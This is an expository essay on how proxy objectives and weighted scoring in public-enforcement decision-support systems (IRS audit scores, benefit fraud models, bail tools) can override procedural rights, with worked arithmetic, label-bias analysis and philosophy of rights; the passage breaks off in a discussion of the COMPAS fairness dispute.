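# Proxy objectives and procedural rights in decision-support systems for public enforcement

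## What enforcement scores do and which rights they touch

Public authorities use software to help officials decide whom to investigate, detain, audit or cut off from benefits. The software turns records about people into a score, a rank or a recommended action. It is called a *decision-support system* if an official still makes the formal decision. Some of these systems are statistical formulas that agencies have used for decades, while newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives its scoring rule from past cases. The law governing these decisions is largely about procedure: whom the official must notify, whom she must hear and who must prove what.

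American judges deciding on bail consult estimates of how likely a defendant is to miss trial or be arrested again before it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) examines this setting and one other. Police forces score people at arrest and map where they expect crime. *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), written for the Law Society of England and Wales, surveys both practices. Tax agencies score returns to choose which ones to audit. Benefit agencies select claims for fraud checks, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Child abuse hotline workers may see a risk score when they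 decide which reports to investigate.

### From a tax return to an appeal

Tax audits show the whole path from data to appeal, because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has publicly described most of it. The IRS says it audits a random sample of returns, derives "norms" from them, and compares other returns against those norms. Because a random sample includes people nobody suspected, the norms describe taxpayers in general. Courts rarely have comparable data. Coston and colleagues point out that the data on new arrests before trial cover only the defendants whom a judge released.

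A formula then scores each return. The IRS fact sheet *The Examination (Audit) Process* (2006), which the agency now keeps as a historical document, says the main score, called DIF (for Discriminant Function), rates a return's potential for change. A companion score rates the potential for unreported income. According to TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, an audit is generally more likely to produce a material change in the tax when the DIF score is higher. The score does not measure dishonesty, and the fact sheet notes that some audits end in a refund.

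IRS staff screen the highest-scoring returns, choose some for audit and mark the items most likely to need review. Whether they screen a given return therefore depends partly on other people's returns and on how many audits the agency can staff. Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, distinguish prediction from decision. The system first estimates something unknown about each candidate, and then an allocation rule, such as "take the hundred highest scores", determines who receives the benefit or burden. Even a perfect prediction would not determine which allocation rule an agency should adopt.

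For the taxpayer, an audit begins with a letter asking for specific documents. The taxpayer has a right to a representative and to know why the IRS wants the information. If the records support every item under review, the audit ends with no change. Otherwise the examiner proposes changes, even if the taxpayer never replies. A taxpayer who disagrees can ask for a conference with a manager or appeal within the agency. In the 2006 account, a taxpayer who reaches no agreement has 30 days to consider the next step. The IRS then issues a notice of deficiency, and the taxpayer has 90 days to petition the Tax Court. She does not have to pay the disputed tax first. A high score can therefore take up much of an honest taxpayer's time, but there are several procedural stages between the score and a bill.

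This outline describes the older DIF score better than the models the IRS has since added. A Mondaq article on audit selection describes machine-learning models layered on top of the DIF score. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) called for better ways to evaluate such models. In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS's inventory of its AI applications was incomplete.

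### Scores about people, rankings of actions

The DIF score makes a prediction about a person's return, and a bail score makes one about a defendant. Other systems rank the actions an official could take. Suppose a system shows a benefits officer three options for a doubtful claim, in order of expected savings: suspend payment today, call the claimant to an interview, or write and ask for documents. Some of these actions involve less procedure than others, so the one that denies the claimant a hearing can rank first. A score about a person carries the same danger once the authority ties a consequence to each score band. *How do 'technical' design-choices … create constitutional dangers?* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) describes how Durham Constabulary in England did this with its HART tool. Only arrested people whom the tool rated a moderate risk could enter a rehabilitation scheme that spared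 them prosecution.

A decision-support system also differs from automated decision-making, where the output takes effect without any official deciding. With decision support, the official can *override* the recommendation, meaning decide to depart from it. One agency can use both. IRS staff choose among high-scoring returns, but TIGTA described other audits that computerised rules start when the return comes in, with little or no examiner involvement. In the British trial, the DWP promises that its staff will always decide the cases the model selects.

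Veale's report recommended that British law specify how much human input takes a decision out of the "solely automated" category. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that people can apply a machine-learned rule by hand, in which case the automation lies in how the rule was made. An official who works case by case through a ranking produced this way is using weights chosen for predictive accuracy, and no policy-maker had to defend each weight.

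### The rights at stake

A *procedural right* concerns how an authority reaches a decision, whatever the outcome. Someone who did commit benefit fraud still has a right to hear the accusation and answer it. People have stronger procedural rights when they have more to lose. Yeung and Harkens note that under English law, an unsuccessful applicant for a driving licence has fairly limited rights, while a defendant on a very serious charge has legal representation, strict rules of evidence and a prosecution that must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Six rights matter most for enforcement scores. The breaches in the table are invented examples.

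| Right | What the authority owes the person | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word of what it proposes to do, and on what ground | A claimant learns from her bank balance that the agency has stopped her benefit |
| Hearing | A chance to answer, with evidence, before the decision takes effect | An officer stops payment over a mismatch in two databases without asking the claimant about it |
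| Reasons | An explanation that the person can check and dispute | An officer can tell a detained man only that his score was high |
| Individual assessment | Attention to the facts of this person's case | An officer detains everyone in the top score band without opening their files |
| Burden of proof | Proof of its own case, where the law puts the burden on the authority | An agency treats a fraud flag as true until the claimant disproves it |
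| Appeal | Review by someone with the power to reverse the decision in time | A tribunal hears the case after the family has lost its home |

In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires notice and an evidentiary hearing before the government ends someone's welfare benefits. A 1988 statute on computer matching requires agencies to verify a match and give the person a chance to answer it before cutting off benefits because of it. The Contrarian's commentary *The Algorithm Said No* cites both rules, and most of its examples of breach involve fully automated systems. Protections like these can fail to cover advisory systems. British data protection law gives people a right to contest fully automated decisions, and Yeung and Harkens argue that people seriously harmed by a recommendation need the same right.

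An official who receives only a score cannot explain how it was produced, which makes the right to reasons especially hard to uphold. Sometimes the authority withholds the explanation deliberately. IBTimes UK reports that the DWP believes some of its model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

### Why a measure replaces the legal purpose

A model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes, but the outcome that matters to the law is seldom recorded. English law allows a court to detain a defendant before trial only if detention is necessary, for instance to stop him from absconding or offending on bail. To predict offending directly, a developer would need a record of every crime in the area and who committed it. Yeung and Harkens think such a record is probably impossible to compile, because many crimes go unreported and many offenders escape detection. Police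 do record arrests, so developers train their models on those instead. Child-protection models have the same problem. They can be trained to predict new reports to the hotline, but Coston and colleagues call these a noisy proxy for harm, because someone can report a family in which nothing is wrong, and a child can suffer without anyone reporting it.

Even complete records would not close the gap between a model's target and an authority's aims, because an authority usually has several aims at once. Barocas and colleagues write that a rule-making body can express different aims through the criteria it picks, while the designers of a predictive model have to combine them all in one target. They add that accurate predictions can still fail to serve the authority's aims. Police forces exist partly to reduce crime, but a good forecast of where crime will happen may only produce more arrests there.

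A *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that developers build or tune a system to improve, standing in for the purpose the law sets. For the DIF score, the proxy objective is the chance of a material change in tax, and the purpose is that people pay the correct amount. *Proxy-objective failure* happens when the system does well on its proxy objective while harming the purpose or the rights it should serve. For example, a benefits agency might tune its recommendations to the money it recovers per hour of staff time. Suspending payment first takes less staff time than writing to claimants and waiting for replies, so the system, working as designed, comes to recommend it. Recovery per hour rises, and some claimants lose their income before anyone has heard them. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O’Sullivan (2026) interprets the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in much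 this way, as the result of a model directed to maximise recovery but not to preserve due process.

In English law, a badly chosen proxy can make a decision unlawful, because officials must take relevant considerations into account and exclude irrelevant ones. Yeung and Harkens conclude that nobody could lawfully be held on remand solely because a tool predicts their re-arrest, since an arrest does not establish an offence. If an arrest score is only one factor among many, the argument also depends on the claim that the risk of arrest has no bearing on the risk of offending, which is harder to defend.

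### Prediction errors and unequal errors

A *false positive* is a person whom the system flags but who does not have the property in question, such as an honest claimant with a fraud flag. A *false negative* is someone who has the property and goes unflagged. Every statistical system produces some of each. Research by Britain's Administrative Fairness Lab, cited by IBTimes UK, found that only 21 per cent of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error. (The figure is for reviews in general, and the new model is only on trial.) Better data might improve that rate, but more accurate prediction does not cure a proxy-objective failure, because a model that predicted every arrest correctly would still be predicting arrests rather than crimes.

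Error rates do involve a right at one point, the choice of the score at which the system flags people. Lowering this cut-off usually catches more of the people the system should catch but also produces more false positives. HART's designers accepted more false positives because they considered missing a dangerous person worse than flagging a harmless one. Yeung and Harkens object that the presumption of innocence requires the opposite weighting.

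Errors can also affect some groups more than others. FedScoop, citing a GAO review, reported that IRS research had found racial disparities in audits, with limited data and outdated models among the possible causes. A *fairness criterion* is a statistical condition that compares groups, for example that false positive rates be equal. An agency can meet such a criterion and still wrong every claimant, for example by stopping benefits without notice or a hearing while making mistakes at the same rate in every group. Unequal errors and a poor proxy can both result from *label bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome a model learns from and the outcome of interest. For example, where police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, arrest records overstate that group's offending.

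There are four views on the remedy. Some researchers would correct the target and its weights to bring the system closer to the law's purpose. Yeung and Harkens would make legal rights mandatory design requirements and drop any tool whose builders cannot show that it complies. Authorities such as the DWP rely on the deciding official, who can override a bad recommendation. Others, including Amnesty International, want authorities to stop scoring people for enforcement altogether. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* covers Amnesty's June 2026 report. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader case against basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do.

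## How a weighted score can rank an unlawful action first

Software that ranks actions has to combine several aims in one number. The simplest way is a *weighted score*: someone rates each option on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight for that criterion, and adds up the results. In symbols, the score of option $a$ is

$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i v_i(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ is the option's rating on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. Designers give larger weights to the criteria they consider more important.

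In an invented example, a benefits agency doubts a claim. Its software rates three options from 0 to 1 on money recovered (weight 0.5), speed (0.3) and respect for procedure (0.2). The law requires the agency to give notice before it suspends a benefit.

| Option | Money recovered | Speed | Respect for procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the benefit without notice | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
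| Give notice first | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Close the file | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The unlawful option, suspension, ranks first even though the designers gave procedure a weight and every rating is accurate. Compared with notice, suspension loses 0.20 on procedure but gains 0.10 on recovery and 0.18 on speed. This is *compensatory scoring*, in which a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. It suits purchases such as laptops, where an agency would accept a slower one at a lower price, but not legal duties, which the agency has to meet regardless of gains on other criteria.

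A larger weight on procedure can move notice ahead of suspension, but the weight needed depends on the claim. In the original claim, suspension leads notice by 0.28 on recovery and speed together, so notice comes first once the procedure weight exceeds 0.28 and the other weights stay the same. (The weights then add up to more than 1, but dividing them all by the same number does not change the order.) Suppose instead that the claimant is about to move abroad, so that immediate suspension would recover everything and a delay would recover little. The recovery ratings become 1.0 for suspension and 0.3 for notice, and notice overtakes suspension only when the procedure weight exceeds 0.53. Even then notice does not come first, because closing the file passes suspension at 0.50 and stays 0.03 ahead of notice at every weight, since both options have the top rating for procedure. An agency that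 tested only the original claim and chose a weight of 0.3 would get an unlawful recommendation for the claimant who is leaving.

### When a weight works like a hard constraint

A *hard constraint* is a condition that an option must meet to be considered, however well it scores. If the agency makes notice a hard constraint, the software removes immediate suspension from the list before ranking the remaining options, and notice comes first with a score of 0.67.

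A large enough weight on procedure has the same effect as a hard constraint. Recovery and speed can add at most 0.8 to any option's score. If the procedure rating is a plain yes or no, a lawful option gets the full procedure weight and an unlawful one gets none. A weight above 0.8 therefore ranks every lawful option above every unlawful one, whatever their other ratings. But if no option is lawful, a weighted score still ranks an unlawful one first, whereas a hard constraint leaves the list empty and the official can see that something is wrong.

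The weight has to be far larger if procedure has a graded rating. Suppose the rating is the share of ten procedural steps that the agency completes. Skipping notice lowers the rating by only 0.1, so the weight must exceed 8 to guarantee that a lawful option wins. Procedure would then count at least sixteen times as much as money recovered. A trivial difference between two lawful options, such as a courtesy call that the law does not require, could outweigh everything else.

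A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from an option's score for breaching a condition, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. In the example, subtracting 0.9 for any breach produces the same ranking as a yes-or-no weight of 0.9. A parallel result holds for problems whose options vary continuously. *Network Cascade Vulnerability using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses a penalty that is zero while an option complies and grows with the size of the violation. It cites 1979 work by Han and Mangasarian showing that such a penalty is exact under mild conditions, meaning that a large enough penalty gives the same answer as the constraint.

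A term that keeps rewarding compliance beyond the required level behaves differently. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise developers of neural networks for using such terms, with fixed weights, to express non-negotiable requirements. Their example is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible, for $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. If the limit is replaced with a weighted term, so that the task is to minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$, the answer for any $c$ below 1 is 90 degrees, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1 it is 0 degrees, where $\sin x$ is well below the limit but $\cos x$ is as large as it can be. No value of $c$ gives 30 degrees. An agency that wanted to keep wrongful suspensions below a set share could have the same trouble, with one weight producing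 far too many suspensions and a slightly larger one producing none at all.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted term is appropriate for a soft preference or for one aim among several, and that it can reproduce a constraint exactly if the problem is convex and the designer knows the right weight. Roughly, a problem is convex if a blend of any two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and scores no worse than the same blend of their scores. The designer seldom knows the right weight in advance. In one experiment they repeat, finding a weight that removed half of a network's parameters took seven rounds of training.

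### Compromises that no weights select

Weighted scoring can also make it impossible for a reasonable option to rank first. Suppose the agency has now established, after a proper hearing, that the claimant owes money. It rates three options on two criteria, the money recovered and the income left to the claimant. Taking everything at once gets (1, 0), writing off the debt gets (0, 1), and collecting in instalments gets (0.45, 0.45). If the two weights add up to 1, instalments always score 0.45. One of the weights must be at least 0.5, so one of the extreme options always scores at least 0.5. No choice of weights puts instalments first, although many officials would consider them the only sensible course.

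*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for weighing several goals at once, calls an option like this unsupported. It is efficient, meaning that no other option on the list is better on one criterion without being worse on another, but no weighted sum selects it. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits the point to Koski in 1985 and to Das and Dennis in 1997, so it was available to designers decades ago. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions and are problematic when nobody knows the shape of the available trade-offs beforehand.

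According to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), each efficient option has some set of weights that selects it if the set of achievable results is convex in the relevant sense. The results of a short menu of separate actions usually don't form a convex set. An agency could still select instalments, the compromise that the weighted score misses, by requiring a rating of at least 0.4 on both criteria or by ranking options by the lower of their two ratings.

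A hard constraint can exclude only the options that a person or a program has recognised as unlawful. Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of unlawful options and 20 of them come before it. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so at least one gets through 64 per cent of the time. Misses may instead share a cause, such as a database field that counts every letter as delivered. If that cause makes the filter miss either all 20 options or none, the chance of any miss falls to 5 per cent, but all 20 then get through together. Any unlawful option the filter misses is then ranked, and it can score higher because it saves time and money.

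### Five routes to an unlawful recommendation

In the example, other criteria outweighed a right. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) lists the value judgements involved in setting up an optimisation problem, including treating a value as an objective when it belongs elsewhere in the model. A car company that really put safety above everything, as the one in their illustration claims to, would keep its cars parked. Safety works better as a constraint on the design of a car that people also want to drive, and notice works better as a constraint on benefit enforcement. But Laufer and colleagues also point out that constraints can be weak ethical measures, since they give no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. If the law sets a minimum of seven days' notice, a score that rewards speed will rank seven days above four weeks, even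 for a claimant who is in hospital and cannot reply in time.

#### The wrong target

An unlawful action can also come first because the score measures the wrong thing. The invented agency's legal purpose is to pay people what they are due, and the score uses money recovered as a proxy for that. Coston and colleagues argue that a model must be valid, meaning it predicts what its designers think it predicts, before anyone can properly judge whether it is fair. Label bias, for example, distorts any comparison of error rates between groups.

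Goodhart's law is the best-known statement of what happens when people pursue a proxy hard: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reformulated in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized the following year. The law is too sweeping if taken literally, because some measures remain useful as targets, and the mathematical work tries to establish which ones.

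Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. They model harder optimisation by considering only cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. An enforcement agency makes a similar selection when it acts only on the highest scores. In the invented agency, $M$ could be the debt the software estimates, $G$ the debt the claimant owes, and $\xi$ the error in the estimate.

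If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, a higher threshold still selects cases with a higher $G$. If the errors are independent and the goal's variance is four times the errors' variance, each extra point of estimated debt eventually adds about 0.8 of a point of real debt. As the threshold rises, the correlation between estimate and debt among the selected cases falls towards zero, but the selected debts still get larger. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

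The result is much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. If large errors also tend to go with small values of the goal, the expected value of the goal can fall to zero as the threshold rises. For the agency, this could happen if a faulty data match sometimes turned a small income into a huge one. People who owed almost nothing would fill the top of its list, and a stricter cut-off would make the results worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which optimising the proxy further does no good but also no harm. All of these cases can arise without anybody gaming the measure. An agency would have to check a sample of its highest-scoring claims to find out which case it was in.

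Weighting speed can also reward the wrong action. Agencies want quick decisions mainly because they want correct decisions sooner, yet in the example, closing the file scores 0.3 for speed without settling anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model in which a machine can stay at an intermediate stage or go on to the real goal. The goal carries a large reward, but reaching it commits the machine to a very long wait elsewhere. If the designers attach even a small reward to the intermediate stage, the machine earns more on average by staying there permanently. The model shows that a small reward for a means can have a large effect when a system acts repeatedly. The result depends heavily on the long wait, so it does not show that every weight on speed is dangerous.

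#### A right with no term

Even a perfect measure of debt would not show whether the claimant had received notice. If the designers leave procedure out of the score, suspension scores 0.75, notice 0.47 and closing the file 0.30. The score includes no penalty for denying notice, so the right to notice is protected only where respecting it happens to save time or money.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for the same limited resources. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because until then the machine can still take resources from that attribute and use them to increase one in its objective. Their example is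 a platform with four aims: advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of its community. When the objective includes only two of these aims, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two are included.

In a benefits agency the shared resource is staff time, so an objective that counts only recovery will take staff time away from hearings. The theorem has less force where respecting a right takes nothing away from recovery, as when a computer sends the notice and the agency would have had to wait anyway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that neglecting an omitted attribute may not be a mistake overall. To prove that losses will be heavy, they need a further condition, roughly that gains elsewhere cannot make up for an ever deeper loss in one attribute.

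Designers may omit a right carelessly or deliberately. Laufer and colleagues observe that nobody can tell which from the model alone, because both produce the same formula. An investigator would need evidence such as minutes, emails or testimony from the people who built the model.

#### Weights retuned to another end

A weighted score can also rank a lawful action first at launch and an unlawful one first later. Suppose the agency launches its system with a procedure weight of 0.30, so that notice beats suspension by 0.77 to 0.75. A year later, a new director wants more savings, and the technical team lowers the weight to 0.25. Suspension now wins by 0.75 to 0.72. Raising the recovery weight from 0.5 to 0.65 would also have put suspension first, even with the procedure weight left at 0.30.

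No one has announced in either case that claimants no longer receive notice. Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights weaken accountability because relaxing a requirement can pass for routine technical tuning. The effect of a weight of 0.25 depends on the other weights and on the units of every rating, so the number has no meaning by itself. A court or a claimant's lawyer can check a rule such as "no suspension without notice." An agency can still abandon such a rule, but it has to change the rule to do so.

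Officials can also choose the weights after choosing the result. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision is optimal for some choice of objective and limits on the options. So a director who calls a recommendation optimal has not yet given a reason for it. The US immigration detention score has changed over the years, and its documented history can be used to test how far weights and rules can drift from their legal purpose.

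#### A lawful option missing from the menu

Software can only rank the options that somebody has entered. If the invented system offers just two, suspending the benefit and closing the file, suspension wins by 0.75 to 0.50. A procedure weight above 0.45 would reverse this, and so would a hard constraint, but the agency would then close the file on every doubtful claim, including the fraudulent ones. Its managers would have a strong incentive to remove the constraint, even though the fault was that nobody had entered the option of writing to the claimant.

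Such an omission can come from how designers represent decisions. To give notice, an agency sends a letter, waits, considers the reply and then decides, and this sequence is awkward to store as a single action with a single rating. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulator's fine, which a model may represent only by its dollar amount, leaving out the deliberation that produces fines. They add that such a simplification can seem self-evident even when it settles an important question. Someone who knows the law and the office should add the missing option, since neither better data nor different weights will supply it.

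### Should rights limit the pursuit of goals?

The arithmetic shows that when a right is given a weight, other factors can outweigh it. Moral philosophers debate whether they ever should, and two ideas from the 1970s have shaped that debate.

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than goals to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a person who can stop three murders only by committing one. On Nozick's view, he must not commit it, even though doing so would mean fewer murders. An agency could tell its system to minimise the total number of unlawful suspensions and give that aim an enormous weight. The system might still recommend suspending one claimant without notice if this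 freed enough staff to prevent three other unlawful suspensions. A side constraint would rule out that suspension even though it would reduce the total.

Nozick's argument starts from the fact that people lead separate lives. A patient who endures a painful treatment to avoid worse pain later is the one who benefits. When an authority imposes a loss on one person for the good of others, the person who bears the loss does not receive the gain. Nozick concludes that talk of an overall social good conceals the use of one person for the sake of others. On this reasoning, the taxpayers' savings do not compensate a claimant who cannot pay her rent.

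Nozick's critics think his argument proves less than he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a utilitarian can think it rational to reduce total harm, whoever suffers it, without imagining society as one large person. On this view, a prudent person looking after herself is only a special case. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely", since people's separateness may justify giving rights some protection without justifying making them absolute. Nozick himself left open whether rights must hold even when violating them would prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

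An agency that borrowed Nozick's idea would keep its structure but drop most of its content. His rights are natural rights against interference, and his minimal state would not redistribute income, so it would have no benefits to suspend. At one point he also defended a weaker kind of right, under which others may cross a person's boundaries if they compensate her fully. That would allow an agency to suspend benefits first and repay them if it turned out to be wrong. But Nozick conceded that such a system still uses people as means. A late payment may also be poor compensation for a family that has already lost its home.

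Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, find side constraints paradoxical. If an unlawful suspension is wrong because of the harm it does, three are normally worse than one, so it seems perverse to forbid one that would prevent three others. Nozick answers that the wrongness does not come from the harm. The two sides disagree about what makes an action wrong, and evidence about benefit systems will not settle that.

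Consequentialists and their critics can still agree that the software should follow strict rules about rights. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2023) explains how John Stuart Mill took rights seriously as a utilitarian. For Mill, a person has a right if society ought to protect her claim, and that depends on how useful the protection is. A consequentialist of this kind can add that agencies measure savings easily but measure harm to claimants badly, so an agency that calculates case by case will breach rights too often. A strict rule could then have better results than a flexible score. This practical argument would weaken if agencies learned to measure the harm well.

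Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, described rights as *trumps* over collective goals and the preferences of the majority. In *Glosses on Dworkin*, Regan (1978) takes this to mean that a right gives a preference extra weight, rather than absolute priority, when a government adds up what its citizens want. He uses Dworkin's example of Lexington Avenue in New York, where Dworkin has no right to drive uptown because even a slight gain in the general welfare would justify making the street one-way downtown. If Dworkin had such a right, a slight gain would not be enough, but a large one might be.

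Regan's version closely matches the weighted score. Suspension would lead notice by 0.28 without the procedure term, and it leads by 0.08 with it. On this account, the claimant would have a right to notice, but one too weak to change the ranking. Regan accepts that rights can be this weak in theory, though he thinks only those with considerable weight make a difference in practice. He does not treat the right to equal concern and respect as a weight, because in his view it is part of the structure of the calculation, which counts everyone's preferences equally. The philosopher Rumbold argues that how well a right resists competing considerations depends on the kind of right it is, which is a reason against giving "procedure" a single weight.

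Brink offers a way to resolve this disagreement by distinguishing two uses of the word "right". It can mean an important consideration that other considerations may outweigh, or the claim that should prevail once everything has been weighed. Constitutional rights in the United States mostly work in the first way. A law that restricts a fundamental right can stand if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and Brink cites a study of federal cases in which 30 per cent of the laws subjected to this test survived. Once a court has ruled, however, the successful party has a right of the second kind, which nobody is meant to weigh again.

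For enforcement scores, this distinction matters more than the choice between Nozick and Mill. When the law already requires notice before a suspension, a court or legislature has weighed the competing interests and could consider the agency's savings in doing so. A designer who gives notice a weight of 0.2 reopens the question without the authority to decide it. A hard constraint leaves the decision with the court or legislature, and one can support it while believing that rights sometimes yield to other interests. But if the law lets an official choose between a letter and an interview, a weighted score may be a reasonable aid.

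Brink warns that a right that overrides every competing consideration needs so many qualifications that few people could state it. For example, the law might allow immediate suspension when a claimant has died or a thief has taken over her account. A filter would block lawful actions if its designer left out such exceptions, and would let unlawful ones through if the designer drafted them badly.

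Rights can also conflict. A claimant may be entitled to see the evidence against her even though it would identify a neighbour to whom the agency promised confidentiality. If the designers make both rights hard constraints, there may be no option that satisfies both. Someone then has to decide which right to override, and the person who loses may still be owed an explanation or compensation. Brink compares this to a hunter who breaks into an empty cabin to telephone for an ambulance. The hunter acts rightly but still owes the owner an apology and the cost of any damage. A weighted score does not record such obligations. It ranks one option above another by a few hundredths of a point, and the official sees only the order.

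## The case for correcting the target and the weights

Many researchers trace most documented proxy-objective failures to a badly chosen target. On this view, an agency can repair them by changing what the model predicts or the weights it puts on costs and benefits.

A few people choose the target early in a project, so they can change it without retraining thousands of officials or waiting for a court. A better target also improves the recommendation for people who would never appeal. Other remedies work less well while the target is bad. If a filter removes the unlawful options from a ranking based on arrests, the lawful ones are still ranked by arrests. An agency that gives up scoring still has to decide whom to investigate, often from the same flawed records.

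### History: health cost in place of health need

The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains that unequal access to care meant white patients sought treatment more often than equally sick Black patients. White patients therefore cost more and received higher scores. Obermeyer's team estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The score gave people a benefit rather than a penalty, but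 researchers have since looked for the same problem in courts and tax audits.

### What label bias does to a forecast

Let $Y$ be the true outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffends, and let $Y'$ be the recorded outcome, such as a new arrest. If the two differ only by random error unrelated to the model's inputs, then with enough data, extra inputs cannot make the forecast of $Y$ worse on average, and the usual advice to use all available information holds. Under label bias, the error is systematic, and that advice can fail.

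Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two models that both learn from $Y'$. The simple one uses only some inputs $X$, such as past arrests. The complex one also uses $Z$, such as the defendant's neighbourhood. Their forecasts are

$$\hat{Y}_X = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X] \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{Y}_{X,Z} = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X, Z]$$

The supplement to the journal version, Zanger-Tishler (2024), gives the exact change in squared error on the true outcome when a designer adds $Z$:

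$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z} - Y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(\hat{Y}_X - Y)^2] = G - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}, Y \mid X)]$$

Here $G$ is the amount by which $Z$ reduces the error in predicting $Y'$, and it is never negative. The more an input improves the forecast of arrests, the larger the covariance term must be for that input to improve the forecast of offending too. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same $X$, those with higher complex forecasts offend more. If it is zero or negative, adding $Z$ makes the forecast of offending worse whenever it changes the forecast.

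A negative covariance arises easily. Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the man who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to be arrested the same number of times. He is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests gives him the higher score, even though he is less likely to offend again.

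The size of the effect can be calculated from a model in the same paper, in which every variable has a variance of 1. Three links have a strength of 0.4: from neighbourhood to arrests, from behaviour to arrests, and from past behaviour to future behaviour. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, adding it to the forecast lowers the squared error for arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises the error for offending from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting the average for everyone. With these values, adding neighbourhood improves the forecast of offending only if its effect on behaviour is above about 0.38, nearly as strong as its effect on arrests.

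The result is hard to test because most criminal data don't show the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out location improved forecasts when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas offended less. It made forecasts worse when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. A designer must therefore defend an assumption about crime before deciding which inputs to use.

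The health data offered a better test because they include later illness as well as cost. The researchers used a synthetic copy of the data, released to protect patients' privacy, to train two models to predict cost. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the sickest patients at every programme size they tried. So a designer who cannot change a bad target can sometimes do better by removing inputs, although a direct measure of illness would be better still.

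An agency can also check its proxy against an outcome it does not produce. Coston and colleagues describe such a check on a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The score predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, and its developers showed that it also identified children at higher risk of emergency treatment for injury. This gives some reassurance, but a second measure can share the faults of the first, since injuries that nobody takes to a hospital appear in neither set of records.

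### How little bias it takes to overturn a fairness finding

Tests of whether a score is fair also depend on recorded outcomes. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In a public dispute over the tool in 2016, both sides used rearrests to measure reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS produced more false positives among Black defendants than among white ones. Its defenders answered that a given score meant the same thing in both groups, a property called calibration.

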